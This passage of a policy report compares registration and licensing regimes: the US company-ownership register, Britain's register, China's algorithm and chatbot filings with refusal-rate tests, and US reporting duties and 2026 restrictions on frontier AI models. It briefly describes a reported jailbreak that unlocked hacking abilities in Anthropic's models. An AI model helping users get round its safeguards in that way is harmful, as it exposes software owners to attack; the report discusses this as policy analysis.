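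FinCEN expected about 32.5 million companies to file beneficial ownership reports, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026). The Corporate Transparency Act exempted 23 categories of business, largely because they already answered to other regulators, which left mostly small companies. The Federal Register notice *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) puts the labour cost of the first year's initial reports at $21.7 billion, or about $670 a company.

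By March 2026 the database held about 16.4 million reports. Fewer companies than that had filed, because a company files again when it corrects or updates its details. At most half of the expected companies had therefore reported. This share is a poor measure of how many would have complied, because the deadline kept changing and was then removed.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | Reporting began, and existing companies had a year to file |
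| 3 December 2024 | A federal judge in Texas blocked the duty nationwide |
| 7 January 2025 | A second Texas judge suspended the reporting rule nationwide |
| 23 January 2025 | The Supreme Court put the first judge's order on hold |
| 18 February 2025 | The second judge did the same with the other order, and FinCEN set a new deadline of 21 March |
| 2 March 2025 | The Treasury announced that it would not enforce the duty against US citizens or domestic companies |
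| 26 March 2025 | An interim rule exempted all domestic companies |
| 14 August 2026 | A final rule made the exemption permanent |

The challengers argued that Congress could not require companies to file reports merely because they exist. The Center for Individual Rights (2026), which represented some of the challengers, told the Supreme Court that the Act applied "without reference to any activity at all". A federal appeals court had rejected that argument, holding that a company's existence is itself economic activity. The Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges on the first day of its 2026 term, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*. The same argument would be harder to make against a duty that begins when a company trains a very large model, because training is an activity.

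Litigation delayed the register but did not end it. No nationwide court order was blocking the duty when the Treasury stopped enforcing it in March 2025.

### Why the Treasury exempted domestic companies

The Act lets the Treasury secretary exempt any class of companies if two other departments agree that their reports would not serve the public interest or be "highly useful" to investigators. The secretary, Scott Bessent, used this power to exempt every domestic company. FinCEN explained in the interim rule that most of them are honest small businesses and that the new administration gave more weight to the companies' costs. It admitted that it could not do the analysis needed to estimate the value of the lost information. It also accepted that criminals might benefit, but noted that banks would still have to ask corporate customers who owned them.

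Since then FinCEN has relaxed that safeguard too. In February 2026 it excused banks from identifying and verifying owners each time a company opens a new account. In November it proposed a rule that would, among other things, "codify beneficial ownership relief", according to Newsroom America.

The Treasury exempted domestic companies of every size and structure from reporting their owners, whoever those owners are, as Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues explain in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. A foreigner who wants to hide can therefore form a company in an American state and report nothing, whereas a foreign company that registers to do business there must still name its foreign owners. If the only problem had been too many harmless filers, the Treasury could have kept the duty for the companies most likely to be shells, such as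 those with no staff or premises.

GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) notes that the Treasury's 2026 assessment of money laundering found shell companies in cases of drug trafficking, cybercrime and fraud. State filings often name a company's officers or managers, who may not be its real owners. The GAO recommended that the Treasury look for ways to fill this gap in ownership information, but the Treasury disagreed.

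### Who searched the database

Use of the database was already low before the exemption. In 2024 FinCEN opened it to a few law enforcement agencies as a trial. The GAO found that by late October four agencies had access, with a combined 100 authorized users, and had run nearly 1,700 searches. Monthly searches fell sharply that October and generally stayed low until at least March 2026. The FBI, the tax authority's criminal investigators and the postal inspectors all left the trial.

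FinCEN blamed the drop in use on the lawsuits, changes to the programme and the 2025 exemption. These may explain why use never recovered, but the first nationwide court order came in December 2024, two months after use fell. Another likely reason is that most companies had until January 2025 to file, so an investigator who searched in 2024 would often have found nothing. The GAO does not report whether any search helped to solve a case.

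In August 2025 FinCEN was handling requests for access to the American register from 22 more federal agencies, but by the end of March 2026 it had completed an agreement with only one office, inside the Treasury. It had also postponed the later stages, which were meant to give access to state and local police. The government cut the register back before most of its intended users could search it, so its value was never fairly tested.

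### Where the American rule stands

The law firm Venable, in *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule* (2026), quotes the Treasury's admission that requiring reports from all US businesses was "in retrospect, an unnecessarily broad approach". Venable also questions calling the exemption "permanent", because Congress has not repealed the Act and a later administration could try to bring reporting back.

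The final rule changed little for businesses, which had been exempt for over a year. FinCEN estimated that it would save them about $233,000 in its first year, according to GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026). GAO also found that the rule should have taken effect after a 60-day delay, and that FinCEN's reason for skipping the delay did not apply.

FinCEN also plans to delete what Americans have already reported, which is the larger change. The small business lobby NFIB (2026) had joined more than 100 organisations in asking for this, arguing that hackers might steal the data. If FinCEN does so, a later government that wanted to restore the register would have to collect nearly all the data again.

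On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026) reports that they call the exemption a repeal by rulemaking. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already started the deletion. Domestic companies remain exempt while the case continues.

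The number of foreign companies that must still report is uncertain, as the GAO gives both 124,000 and about 20,000. The database held about 15,000 reports from foreign companies in March 2026, so the compliance rate was at most 75 per cent if the smaller figure is right and at most 12 per cent if the larger one is.

### The British register of company owners

Britain has also required companies to report the people who control them since 2016, and it has kept its register. Companies file the names with Companies House, the national company registry, which publishes them free of charge. The register covers millions of companies, most of them small, which shows that a register can last despite its size, at least where companies already file accounts and other details with the same office. The US federal government had no such routine filing to add a question to, because American companies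 are formed under state law.

The British register was weak on accuracy because for years Companies House had to accept any properly completed filing and had little power to question its contents. In 2018 a court convicted a businessman, Kevin Brewer, of false filing after he set up companies in politicians' names without their knowledge. He said he had wanted to show how easy it was.

Parliament responded to such weaknesses by strengthening the register. A 2023 law gave Companies House powers to query and reject filings, and in November 2025 the office began requiring identity checks for directors and controlling owners, with a transition period for existing ones. These checks will make it harder to register a company in an invented or stolen name, but they will do less to stop a real person who agrees to pose as the owner, since proving someone's identity does not prove that they control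 the company.

Publication probably helped the register survive until Parliament fixed it, because journalists, campaigners and banks could look up owners, notice absurd entries and complain. Only officials could search the US register, so when the government dropped the requirement, millions of business owners no longer had to file and almost nobody outside government lost a tool they had been using.

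### Three causes of failure

A registration duty can fail because it covers too many low-risk filers, because nobody uses the filings, or because it loses political support. Europe's notification duty suffered mainly from the first problem and apparently from the second. The American register had all three, but the timing suggests that the loss of political support was decisive. On 18 February 2025, FinCEN set a new deadline and was planning to give priority to the riskiest companies. Two weeks later, with no new evidence about the register, the Treasury dropped the duty for domestic companies.

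A registry of a few dozen large AI developers would be unlikely to have the first problem. If 30 developers each spent $1 million a year on their filings, the total would be $30 million, less than a seven-hundredth of the first-year cost that FinCEN estimated for company owners. The problem would return only if legislators lowered the threshold enough to include thousands of small developers.

A more serious threat is that officials will not use the filings. An office can read 30 filings in a week and still do nothing with them, and if the registry were confidential, no outsider could ask why. The registry would also be hard to defend at budget time if officials could not name a decision that the filings had improved.

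Loss of political support is the greatest danger to a registry, because it can end even one that is cheap and well run. Thirty rich companies can organise against paperwork far more easily than millions of shopkeepers can, and each can afford its own lobbyists, although politicians gain fewer votes by relieving them. A new administration may also dislike the duty itself, as the US government showed when it withdrew its planned rule on reporting large training runs.

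The design of a registration law affects how easily a government can drop the duty to register. The Corporate Transparency Act let the Treasury Secretary, with the agreement of two other cabinet members, exempt almost everyone it covered. Legislators who want an AI registry to outlast a change of government could leave out that power, or at least require their own approval for its use.

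## China's filing system for algorithms and chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has required companies to file details of their recommendation algorithms since March 2022 and of their public chatbots and image generators since August 2023. The CAC also operates as a Communist Party office under a different name, and much of its work is controlling what people see online.

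Hadfield mentions China's registers in a footnote as the exception to a general lack of such registers. They are a good test of the claims that officials learn from the filings and that a register can stay separate from licensing.

### The algorithm filing

The 2022 rules apply to services that use algorithms to decide what people see, such as news feeds, short-video apps and search engines, and to systems that dispatch delivery drivers. Only services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilisation" must file. The rules set no numerical threshold for either, so coverage depends on how officials interpret these terms.

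A company must file within 10 working days after launching the service, so this is registration rather than prior approval. It must submit its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024. The CAC then has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display, according to China Law Translate's *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services* (2022). A company that files late or lies can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000.

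The public sees very little of a filing. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, studied the first 30 entries, which the CAC published in August 2022. Most were a single page of short answers. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, gave only an easily guessed description, that the algorithm adds up a topic's popularity in searches, discussions and shares and multiplies the total by an interaction rate.

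Sheehan and Du learned more from the user manual for companies, which included screenshots of the online forms. Companies had to name every training data set and its source, state whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. They did not have to hand over the algorithm or its code, contrary to what some observers had assumed.

In January 2023, a second set of rules extended the algorithm filing to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, voices, images or video. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, explain that both the company offering such a service and the company supplying the technology must file. The search company Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and once for its business customers.

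### How the chatbot filing became an approval

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI. AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* would have required companies to submit a security assessment before offering a product to the public, and this was the clause that mattered most to them. The final version, issued that July as "interim measures", told providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms as the 2022 rules required. It no longer said the assessment had to come before release, so on paper a chatbot company did not have to wait any longer to launch than a video app did.

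In practice the CAC set up a separate and much harder procedure for public generative AI services, which lawyers call the large model filing. Bit Wise's interviewees described it like this:

1. The company files its algorithm in the ordinary way, which is largely a formality.
2. It sends the provincial office of the CAC a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
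3. It creates test accounts, through which officials or their contractors question the model before the public can use it.
4. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again, for as many rounds as they want.

The lawyers disagreed about whether the company or the regulator starts the process, and about whether provincial offices run tests or only forward papers to Beijing. They agreed that the tests focus on content. One pointed out that a company cannot really fail, because it can change the model and try again, but some companies may repeat this for a long time.

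The capital has tried to speed up filing by giving each company individual guidance, and its average filing time has fallen to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Foreign companies may wait longer. Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's phones, completed its filing only in July 2026, according to Xinhua's notice of seven newly filed on-phone services (2026), although it had been available to American customers since October 2024. The notice doesn't give the date of Apple's application, so the regulator may be responsible for only part of the delay.

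Scholars disagree about whether the procedure amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many AI firms only had to register their assessments with local offices and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan found that regulators treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. Zhang's description fits the text of the measures, but what the lawyers saw supports Sheehan's finding. By the definitions used here, the large model filing is de facto licensing, since the authority can stop a launch by not accepting the papers.

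### The question banks

Companies prepare for the assessment using *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. A company must write a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should answer. The company then samples questions and scores the model's responses.

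| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The limit on refusals matters because the easiest way to make a chatbot politically safe is to have it avoid politics altogether. A model fails if it declines to answer more than 15 of 300 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. The blocked keyword list must contain at least 10,000 entries.

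These are demanding tests of what a chatbot tells the public, but none of the five groups covers dangerous abilities, such as helping someone design a weapon or evading human control. The company writes the questions and marks the answers itself, which would make the scores easy to inflate if officials couldn't check them with their own test accounts. The American lobbying and ownership registers never had such a check. Officials can't check the training data this way, because the company keeps the data and only describes it to them. A national standard replaced the TC260 document in November 2025.

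### Apps built on a filed model

Most companies that offer an AI feature don't train a model. They send their users' requests to another company's model through a software connection called an API. The CAC created a lighter procedure for these companies, called registration, which its local offices handle. Registration still involves a kind of permission, since registered apps are "allowed" to go online, according to the Beijing cyberspace office's list of registered services (2026). Under the TC260 document, a service built on another company's model must use one that has completed its filing, which excludes unfiled foreign models.

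The CAC's announcement of filed services for September and October 2026 gives the latest totals. Apps must also display the name and filing number of the model they use, so a customer or an app store can check them against the public list.

| Date | Services that completed the large model filing | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

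The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC accepted about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026, so the approval process has not severely restricted the industry.

Algorithm filings are on a separate website and are not in these totals. In April 2025, Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,234 deep synthesis filings and 505 generative AI records, and found that the two lists together were growing by 250 to 300 entries a month. If that pace held, they would have contained between 8,200 and 9,100 entries by October 2026, not counting recommendation algorithms.

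In September and October 2026, only one of the roughly 1,100 services already on the list changed its filed information. Companies revise chatbots often, so the public entries don't record each new version. Officials may still hear about updates privately. Bit Wise's interviewees described continuing contact between companies and the CAC after launch.

### What outsiders learned from the entries

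Trivium, a research firm, combined the public records into a spreadsheet. Each record gives the tool's name, owner, province and approval date, and sometimes a line on its purpose. From these records, Trivium estimated that about 2,000 companies offered generative AI to the Chinese public, and that organisations with ties to the state had registered about 22 per cent of the tools. Thirteen foreign multinationals had registered 0.5 per cent. The United States has no comparable list.

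The records don't reliably show which companies are at the frontier. DeepSeek, whose model had surprised the world that January, had three entries, while the games and internet company NetEase had 37. Developers described 971 of the listed tools as "large models", but Trivium's analyst suspected that most were lightly modified copies of a few leading ones. The entries omit training compute, data sources and test results, the information Hadfield most wants, though China's regulator receives some of this privately.

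The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate the compliance rate or tell how many companies gave up, how many are still waiting or what officials made them change. According to Bit Wise, the news site 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models and that about 45 per cent had completed the filing. But universities and research institutes had built 60 of them and may never have meant to release them. If none of those 60 had completed the filing, the share among the rest was about 56 per cent, and some of the others were probably still waiting for approval.

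The interim measures also leave a gap in coverage, because they exempt research and any model that a company does not offer to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train the country's most powerful model and use it internally without filing, while a small shop's chatbot would need a registration. McKernon and colleagues' proposal would miss internal models too, but it would at least identify the largest models on sale, whereas China's rules select models for their influence over the public, regardless of size.

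### Services that have not filed

The written penalties in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* are modest. Where no other law applies, officials can warn a provider, order it to correct the problem and, if it refuses, suspend the service. The final text omits the draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan.

The main threat to developers who don't file is removal from the market. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI, with unfiled models first on its list of targets. By early July its local offices had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to Xinhua's report on the first phase of the campaign (2026). That is over six times the number of services and apps on the CAC's two lists at the end of October. The total includes websites and small AI agents and covers every kind of violation, from poisoned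 training data to missing labels, so not all of these products evaded filing. The CAC has not said how many were unfiled.

Huawei added a check of AI filings to its app store during the same campaign. Because the store refuses unfiled apps, a developer that stays off the register loses customers, so *S* in the deterrence condition turns negative and it hardly matters that the fine is small. Hadfield hopes commercial buyers will have the same effect, but China relies on a few large platforms that already answer to the regulator for what they carry. A duty on those platforms is much easier to enforce than one on thousands of businesses.

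Officials summon companies more often than they fine them. MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026) reports that the CAC's local offices summoned the operators of 5,811 websites and platforms of all kinds in 2025 and fined 521. When three platforms broke the rules on labelling AI-generated content in April 2026, regulators made inquiries, issued warnings, ordered the platforms to fix the problem and penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). The campaign's later phase focused on fake content, impersonation and harm to minors. Most of the American registers lack such consequences for conduct, but the Chinese measures mainly concern what people can read and watch.

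### Regulatory skill or content control

Some analysts think China's registers help its government learn about the technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes the algorithm registry as a reusable tool with which regulators build "bureaucratic know-how". Sheehan and Du argue that before 2022 officials did not know what information they lacked, and that they could see from even a thin filing where to demand more. Officials began with little technical knowledge. In one meeting, staff from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to explain their algorithms to the CAC in metaphors and simplified language.

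Later developments fit this account quite well. Within eighteen months the CAC had gone from collecting forms to testing models. It then began treating apps separately from the models they run on, so it did not have to test the same model hundreds of times, and it has since added categories for AI that runs on phones and for chatbots that imitate human companions. Hadfield's seed crystal would grow in much the same way. These changes suggest that the CAC has learned to process filings. It is harder to judge whether its officials understand the models better, because the assessments are secret, and lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had handed some of the testing to contractors and was struggling with the number of applications.

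Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed AI registers in 2024, sees China's primarily as a tool for aligning algorithms with the Party's political and social agenda. The filing criteria, which concern public opinion and social mobilisation, support this view, as does the content of the tests. Sheehan and Du note that citizens have no part in deciding what counts as a risk. In Bovens's terms, the CAC is a powerful forum because it can question a company, judge its answers and keep its product off the market. But the public can't see the company's account or the CAC's judgement, so nobody holds the CAC accountable for how it uses that power.

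Both readings can be right, because a censor also has to learn how the technology works. It is harder to say how much of the system would work for other governments without the CAC's other powers. The agency supervised online speech before generative AI existed, it can have foreign services blocked, and platforms are used to removing whatever it objects to. An American agency that tested chatbots for their political answers would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. A democracy could copy the public list, the displayed filing number and the app store check, which don't depend on such powers. But without the power to hold back a launch, it would probably get fuller lists than it has now and much less control than the CAC has over what the listed models do.

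### Further legislation

China still has no general law on AI, and its chatbot rules are still "interim" after more than three years. The *Cyber and Information Industry Weekly* (2026), a bulletin from a Chinese industrial security research centre, reports that on 31 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on an Artificial Intelligence Law. The same issue reports plans for a compulsory national safety standard for AI agents.

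A compulsory standard would openly go beyond registration. The large model filing came to do so without any change to the published rules. A new law could either write the CAC's approval into statute or limit it. One lawyer in Bit Wise's study expected the CAC's practice to shape the text of the law: "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

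## Reporting of large training runs to the US government

Like China, the US government ended up with something close to an approval system, but by a different route. It first required developers to report large training runs, dropped that requirement after less than fifteen months, and in June 2026 held back the newest models of two developers, one by order and the other by request.

### The 2023 reporting duty

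On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. The duty, which the department restated in a Federal Register notice (2024), applied to any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at dangerous tasks, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws, or evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block users' access to those abilities.

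The order also set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which New York later adopted, and a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

Owners of large computing clusters separately had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. A cluster counted if fast links joined its machines and it could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about twelve days. Officials could compare the cluster reports with the training reports and ask about any huge cluster with no reported run. But they could not do this for a cluster a tenth as fast, which its owner did not have to report even though it could finish the same run in about four months.

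The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps the president ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. Under the Act the government can demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, which is far more than most registrars can do. The department therefore justified the reports by defence needs. It wanted to know whether good models would be available to arms manufacturers, how reliable and secure they were, and what an enemy might do with them. Officials could question a developer, but the reporting requirement did not let them forbid a training run or a release.

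### The quarterly rule

In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. A company would email the department about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete filing and seven days to answer a request for clarification. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven further quarters before it could stop reporting.

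The questions had to cover the company's training plans, the security of its training process, who held the model's weights (the numbers training produces) and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The department could also ask about anything else related to safety or national security.

This required notification at an earlier stage than McKernon and colleagues proposed, and unlike their registry it covered models that a company meant to use only internally. But a company that decided in late April to start a run in June would not report it until mid-July, when the run was already under way. The duty bound only Americans, American organisations and people in the United States.

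The department expected between zero and 15 companies to meet the reporting threshold, all of them rich, and noted that virtually every model then in use fell below it. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

### What the government collected, and how the duty ended

On 26 January 2024, without waiting for the rule, the department sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as building or planning such models, and it collected answers. The notice does not include the number of companies that replied or any of their replies. Under the Defense Production Act, the department must keep the answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence, so outsiders cannot check them or easily tell whether they influenced a decision.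 The survey could not find unknown developers, because the department had to choose whom to ask. The quarterly rule would have required companies to come forward themselves.

President Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The quarterly reporting rule was still a proposal, and the regular reports never began.

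Cost can hardly explain this, since the duty would have covered at most 15 rich companies. The duty was even easier to end than the register of company owners because it rested on an executive order, which a new president can revoke with a signature.

The government still had access to some new models through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research agency in the Commerce Department. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered their major models before and after release. The agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for publishing test results.

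Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, wrote that without early reports, a government might learn of a powerful new model only from a company's blog post and then respond with "miscalibrated clampdowns". Testers would also have less time to prepare.

### The voluntary order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government examine such models early. Koonin (2026) notes in *Regulating AI Development* that the order was a scaled-back version of a draft Trump had withdrawn, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

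| | Quarterly rule proposed in 2024 | Framework in the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations in training | Cyber abilities above a classified threshold |
| Timing | Every quarter, looking six months ahead | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| What officials receive | Written answers | Access to the model |
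| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using secret tests of their hacking abilities. These tests are probably a better guide to danger than FLOP, but developers have to ask whether they are covered, whereas they could check a compute threshold themselves. The framework also lets officials and developers choose together which "trusted partners" get a model early.

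By its terms, the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also does not change the powers agencies already have under other laws, or create rights that anyone could enforce against the government.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, noted that major developers might decline to join the voluntary scheme, that its secret criteria might be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Within two weeks, it had become unclear whether developers could decline.

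### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

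The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another US company had reportedly told senior officials about a method that unlocked hacking abilities the safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic replied that the method essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

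The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department often sends such letters about chip sales to China and does not publish them. No previously known letter had restricted every foreigner in the world.

The legal basis was weak. Lutnick justified a restriction that covered all countries by citing a rule about military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. He also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although industry had received three official opinions since 2009 that remote use of software is not one. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought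 the department lacked it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might answer. Access to a model may leak some of its technology, because a rival can send it huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But export rules do not treat source code as "released" merely because a skilled engineer could laboriously reconstruct it from the software, and distillation looks similar. The essay concludes that the directive's legal backing was novel and uncertain.

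No court settled the question while the models were unavailable. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted American organisations from the controls on Mythos 5, but not from those on Fable 5. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and the models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

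According to DW, Anthropic had promised in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. So a compulsory reporting duty had returned, 17 months after Biden's ended, as a condition in a letter to a single company.

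### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models, but on 26 June it released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said such a process should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

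The delay lasted about twelve days, but it raised the question of whether officials were singling out Anthropic. The Pentagon had been fighting the company since February over the terms on which the armed forces could use its models, and some observers saw the June letter as another move against it in that dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested the same, and called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". The request to OpenAI is evidence against this view. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, read it as a sign that the new policy covered the whole industry. Both explanations could be true, since officials may have a general policy and still apply it more harshly to a company they dislike.

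### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the government's steps amount to licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He writes that no single step created a licensing regime, but together they let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI agreed to a request two weeks after seeing what had happened to a rival that received an order. Conner concludes that the scheme is voluntary "in name only".

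Critics on the right reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order was a compulsory approval regime in disguise from the beginning. RANE, a risk consultancy, worries more about the economic effect, warning that limits on releases could slow American companies and help Chinese ones win customers abroad.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, testified for the government before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). Responding to a report that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter to Anthropic, he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He said such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments. He described the voluntary order as the current framework and expected further rules.

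This legal position is reasonable. The order's denial of licensing covers only what the order itself authorises, and the letter relied on a different law. Anthropic also released Fable 5 without waiting for permission, and the government acted afterwards, which is closer to a product recall than a licence.

But when asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That answer is hard to reconcile with a framework that developers are free to ignore. The regime is de facto licensing by the definition used here, because it is voluntary on paper but the authority has blocked one release and delayed another. These two interventions do not prove that every later release had to wait for approval.

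The rules are secret. An official said in August that the framework was ready, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House declined to publish it, and several senators wrote to ask for details. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare, found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and that it was unclear which models it covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

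Conner argues that secrecy also makes abuse hard to detect, because outsiders cannot tell it from legitimate action. He imagines an administration that names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election but not the other's, or that holds back a model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested sells its own. He offers no evidence that either has happened, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

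### What a registry in statute would have added

In the June episode, the US government had enough information about Fable 5 but mostly lacked a settled procedure for acting on it. Anthropic says it had worked with US officials and others for weeks before the launch to test the safeguards, and Kessler said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. Better information therefore probably would not have prevented the episode, although Belfield's warning about clampdowns suggests that it would have.

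A registry required by law could still have improved the evidence. Under the 2024 proposal, every frontier developer would have reported red-team results on how well its models find and exploit software flaws. When Anthropic claimed that GPT-5.5 could do what the jailbroken Fable had done, officials could have checked the claim against OpenAI's filing. Belfield describes a similar check on a single company. Training time, compute, amount of data and expected ability should be roughly in proportion, and a mismatch gives officials a reason to ask more questions. If a company names its testers before training, officials can later ask whether they got the time and support it promised.

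Koonin doubts how far anyone can verify such reports, because from outside, training a model on a rented cluster looks much like forecasting the weather. This is a strong objection to a global treaty, his main concern, but a weaker one to a domestic registry of a few companies with enormous data centres. Belfield notes that satellites can often see the power supplies of such data centres. Koonin also thinks domestic oversight can make companies within a country more transparent and accountable, even if it cannot restrain development elsewhere.

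A statute would also have made the filing criteria public. A developer could calculate whether it had passed 10^26 operations, and no official could quietly change the threshold. But the filing criteria would not establish which dangers justify pulling a model from sale, and Hadfield's off-switch has the same gap. Congress would have to write a separate test for that, which would be much harder to agree on than a compute threshold.

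The most useful addition may be a law requiring the government to publish each suspension with its reasons, which could still keep developers' filings confidential. The public learned what was in Lutnick's letter because Bloomberg obtained and published it four days later, and the letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The 2024 rule would not have required the government to publish its decisions, since it covered only what companies told officials.

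In an essay on the June order, Just Security predicted that courts would quickly frustrate any permit system without a basis in law. But the controls on Anthropic ended a week after the first lawsuit, before a court could do much about them. OpenAI had even less to challenge in court, because it had agreed to a request. A statute could give developers a written decision, a deadline and a right to appeal in court. Conner wants all of these protections in some form, plus a possible override by Congress, but would still let the president restrict a dangerous model for a limited time. Anthropic asked for something close to this on the day it lost its models, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process.

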